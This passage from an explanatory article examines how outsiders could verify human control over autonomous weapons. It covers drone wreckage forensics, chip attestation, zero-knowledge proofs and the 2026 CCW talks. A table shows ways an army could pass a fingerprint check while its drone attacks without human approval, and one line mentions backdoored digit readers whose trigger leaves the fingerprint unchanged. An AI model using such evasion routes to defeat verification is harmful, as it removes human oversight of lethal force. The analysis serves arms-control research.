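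His method needs no cooperation from the drone's owner. Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones and lost many of them, so an opponent or an independent group can collect the wrecks. Investigators would search them for flight logs, images and video, trace the components, and work out how the hardware and software fit together. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, already does this kind of work on hardware.

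Kallenborn considers the lack of any means of receiving remote commands strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. A chip designed for AI isn't conclusive, because a piloted drone may use one to process video or to steer in the last seconds of flight. He considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that the drone had no autonomous capability.

Some invented figures show why the presence and absence of the chip count so differently. Suppose investigators start with a 20 per cent suspicion that a drone attacked by itself, and that 95 per cent of autonomous drones and 60 per cent of piloted ones carry an AI chip. If they find a chip, their suspicion should rise only to

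$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.28.$$

If they find none, it should fall to 3 per cent. The second result holds only if few autonomous drones work without a chip, and Kallenborn himself mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A crude weapon that fires at anything warm and moving might need only an ordinary processor.

A drone's behaviour in flight also hints at whether a person was controlling it. A drone that reacts faster than a person could, or one of several hundred that all adapt to events at once, probably isn't under a pilot's direct control. Investigators could still mistake a human decision for a machine's. If an officer picks a truck and software then guides the drone onto it, the drone will follow the truck's swerves faster than a pilot could. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable may also lack a radio receiver,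 and if the cable came off in the crash, the wreckage could look like that of an autonomous drone.

Owners can make the work harder with encryption or a self-destruct charge. Investigators have reference data for many commercial drones but not for military ones. An enemy that recovers the wreck can plant or delete files before showing them to anyone, so the owner can dismiss the findings. A neutral team that collected several wrecks from the same battle would be more convincing, but it would still be reporting an attack that had already happened. Kallenborn accepts this and hopes that the risk of exposure and sanctions will deter the worst uses.

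### What a matching fingerprint shows

Attestation could in principle give the enemy government evidence before an attack. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, discusses attestation hardware for a different purpose, a US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs. Data-centre chips would use cryptography to report how much work they had done without revealing secret details of the training.

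On the example drone, a small piece of permanent code in the chip would compute a fingerprint of the software before running it. An inspector would send the chip a new random number, and the chip would sign the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector would then compare the fingerprint with the one for the version the army declared. The random number prevents the army from replaying an old answer.

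A match shows that this chip loaded the declared program. How the drone behaves is another question:

| What the army does | Fingerprint | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the declared program with "approval required" on | Matches | Waits for an officer |
| Turns the setting off in a file that the fingerprint doesn't cover | Matches | Attacks alone |
| Has a program at the ground station approve every request | Matches | Attacks with no human decision |
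| Corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | Doesn't match | Waits for an officer |

The army could fix the problem in the second row by including the settings file in the fingerprint. The ground station and any other computer that can trigger the release would need their own attestation. In the case in the last row, every harmless update would trigger a false alarm until the army declared the new version.

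The inspector also needs to know what the declared program does. If it is a short program that checks for a signed approval, an expert could read it or check a formal proof. Reading a neural network's weights is much less informative. Help Net Security notes that research into how networks work internally hasn't yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. The sabotaged digit readers described earlier would have the same fingerprint before and after their trigger appeared.

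Verification also depends on trusting the chip that signs the drone's reports. The army won't want a rival's chip in its drones, and the rival has no reason to trust signatures from a chip that the army made. An inspection also checks the software only at the time it takes place. To show that nobody had changed the software since, the drone would have to keep sending signed reports, and the radio signals could give away its position.

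### Access that reassures and exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because verifying compliance can put the inspected state at risk. A state needs to see enough of a rival's forces to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer a working agreement to none. Daley applies this general argument to AI.

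Daley's historical example is the 1963 test-ban talks. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. If each inspection had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation (an invented figure), seven inspections would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing it and three would have a 66 per cent chance. Neither government could calculate how much uncertainty to accept or how much spying each visit would allow. They also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

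The drone's maker would face the same conflict. The maker could hand over the monitor's code to convince the enemy government that the drone stays out of the hospital zone. But the code would also reveal how the monitor detects false satellite signals, which the army wants to keep secret.

Cryptography eases part of this problem. Gubrud and Altmann's fingerprints let the army commit to a record without showing it to anyone. A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The army could publish the fingerprint of its monitor, then prove that the program with that fingerprint never allows a release without a signed approval. The enemy would see neither the code nor the proof of its correctness. Doing this for a proof as long as seL4's would probably take a great deal of computation, but a small permission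 check is a more realistic candidate.

The method works only for a statement that somebody can formalise, so it wouldn't help with the rule about surrender. It also covers only a program, so an inspector must still confirm that this program controls the drone's release mechanism. That takes physical access, during which the inspector may see the antennas, the armour and how many drones are in the hangar.

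Even data that look harmless can reveal secrets. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish", but each string has a timestamp. If the timestamps show attacks rising from 40 a day to 400, anyone who reads them can tell that an offensive has begun. Daley warns that better AI analysis will make this problem worse, because the software that helps inspectors find violations also helps them infer secrets. If the parties respond by sharing less, doubts about compliance remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use them to demand more intrusive checks.

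One way around these difficulties is to monitor physical infrastructure. Daley starts from large data centres and their power supplies because they are hard to hide. Help Net Security suggests monitoring the computing power that states devote to military AI. This might work for the largest models, but it would miss the vehicle-recognition network on the example drone, which is small enough for a laboratory to train on a few ordinary computers.

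### The elements agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 5 September 2026, its group of experts agreed on a non-binding report containing "elements" of a possible future instrument, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

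A week later, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the elements, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply to it, and require control and human judgement to ensure that its use complies with those laws. They also include measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The remaining elements concern responsibility and accountability.

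The description is based on what a weapon can do. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the talks that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The example drone would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even while "approval required" was on, as long as the army could turn that setting off. This closes a gap in the American directive, which relies on what a weapon is intended to do. It also makes the enemy government's task harder, because a hidden capability now matters even if the army never uses it.

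An earlier draft from July contained a more direct demand for evidence. Its paragraph 39(c) set requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapons' operation, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC called such requirements essential. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed all references to these four qualities, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It says some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate also complained, without naming the delegations, that a few had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

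The removal matters because an outsider could ask for evidence of two of the four words. A record of trials could be evidence of reliability, and something like Gubrud and Altmann's engagement records could be evidence of traceability. But the July draft didn't provide for inspectors either, so each state would have judged its own weapons.

The same is true of the duties that remain, such as those in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version the expert group provisionally agreed in December. The *Rolling text* asked states to review weapons for legality, test them in realistic simulations, limit where and for how long they operate, and investigate incidents through "internal mechanisms". It also encouraged states to share their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. The chair's September summary mentions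 no inspections or reports to other states. Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data. In effect, each state judges for itself whether it understands and controls its weapons, and a rival has to trust that judgment.

### The November decision

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Supporters argue that national rules will differ and that armies are already fielding autonomous weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle, Human Rights Watch's deputy arms director, calls treaty talks with a deadline "the only credible way" to deal with the danger.

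The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that goes further than the elements. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The Red Cross's reasons are humanitarian, but outsiders could also check the restriction on objects fairly easily. A burnt-out bus, for example, would be visible evidence of a violation if investigators could establish that an autonomous weapon hit it. The ban on targeting people would be harder to check, because a body doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

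Russia told the September session that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. According to Reuters, the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. It praised the new description of autonomous weapons and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to them.

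The American delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, partly to build confidence. This avoids the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because each state decides what to reveal, but for the same reason it would do little to convince a government that suspects cheating.

In October seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, called for a draft treaty within a year. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, instead proposed finishing a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

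The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The parties did not commit to binding rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

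A binding treaty wouldn't necessarily be easier to verify, as the ban on blinding lasers shows. The expert group could make some progress on evidence whatever legal form it recommends. France has already listed the technical content of tests, the review of modified weapons and the practical side of accountability as unfinished work. If states used a common format for test results or engagement records, investigators would at least know what to request after a suspicious attack. Türkiye would probably object to any duty to hand over software, and the group needs its consent as much as any other state's.
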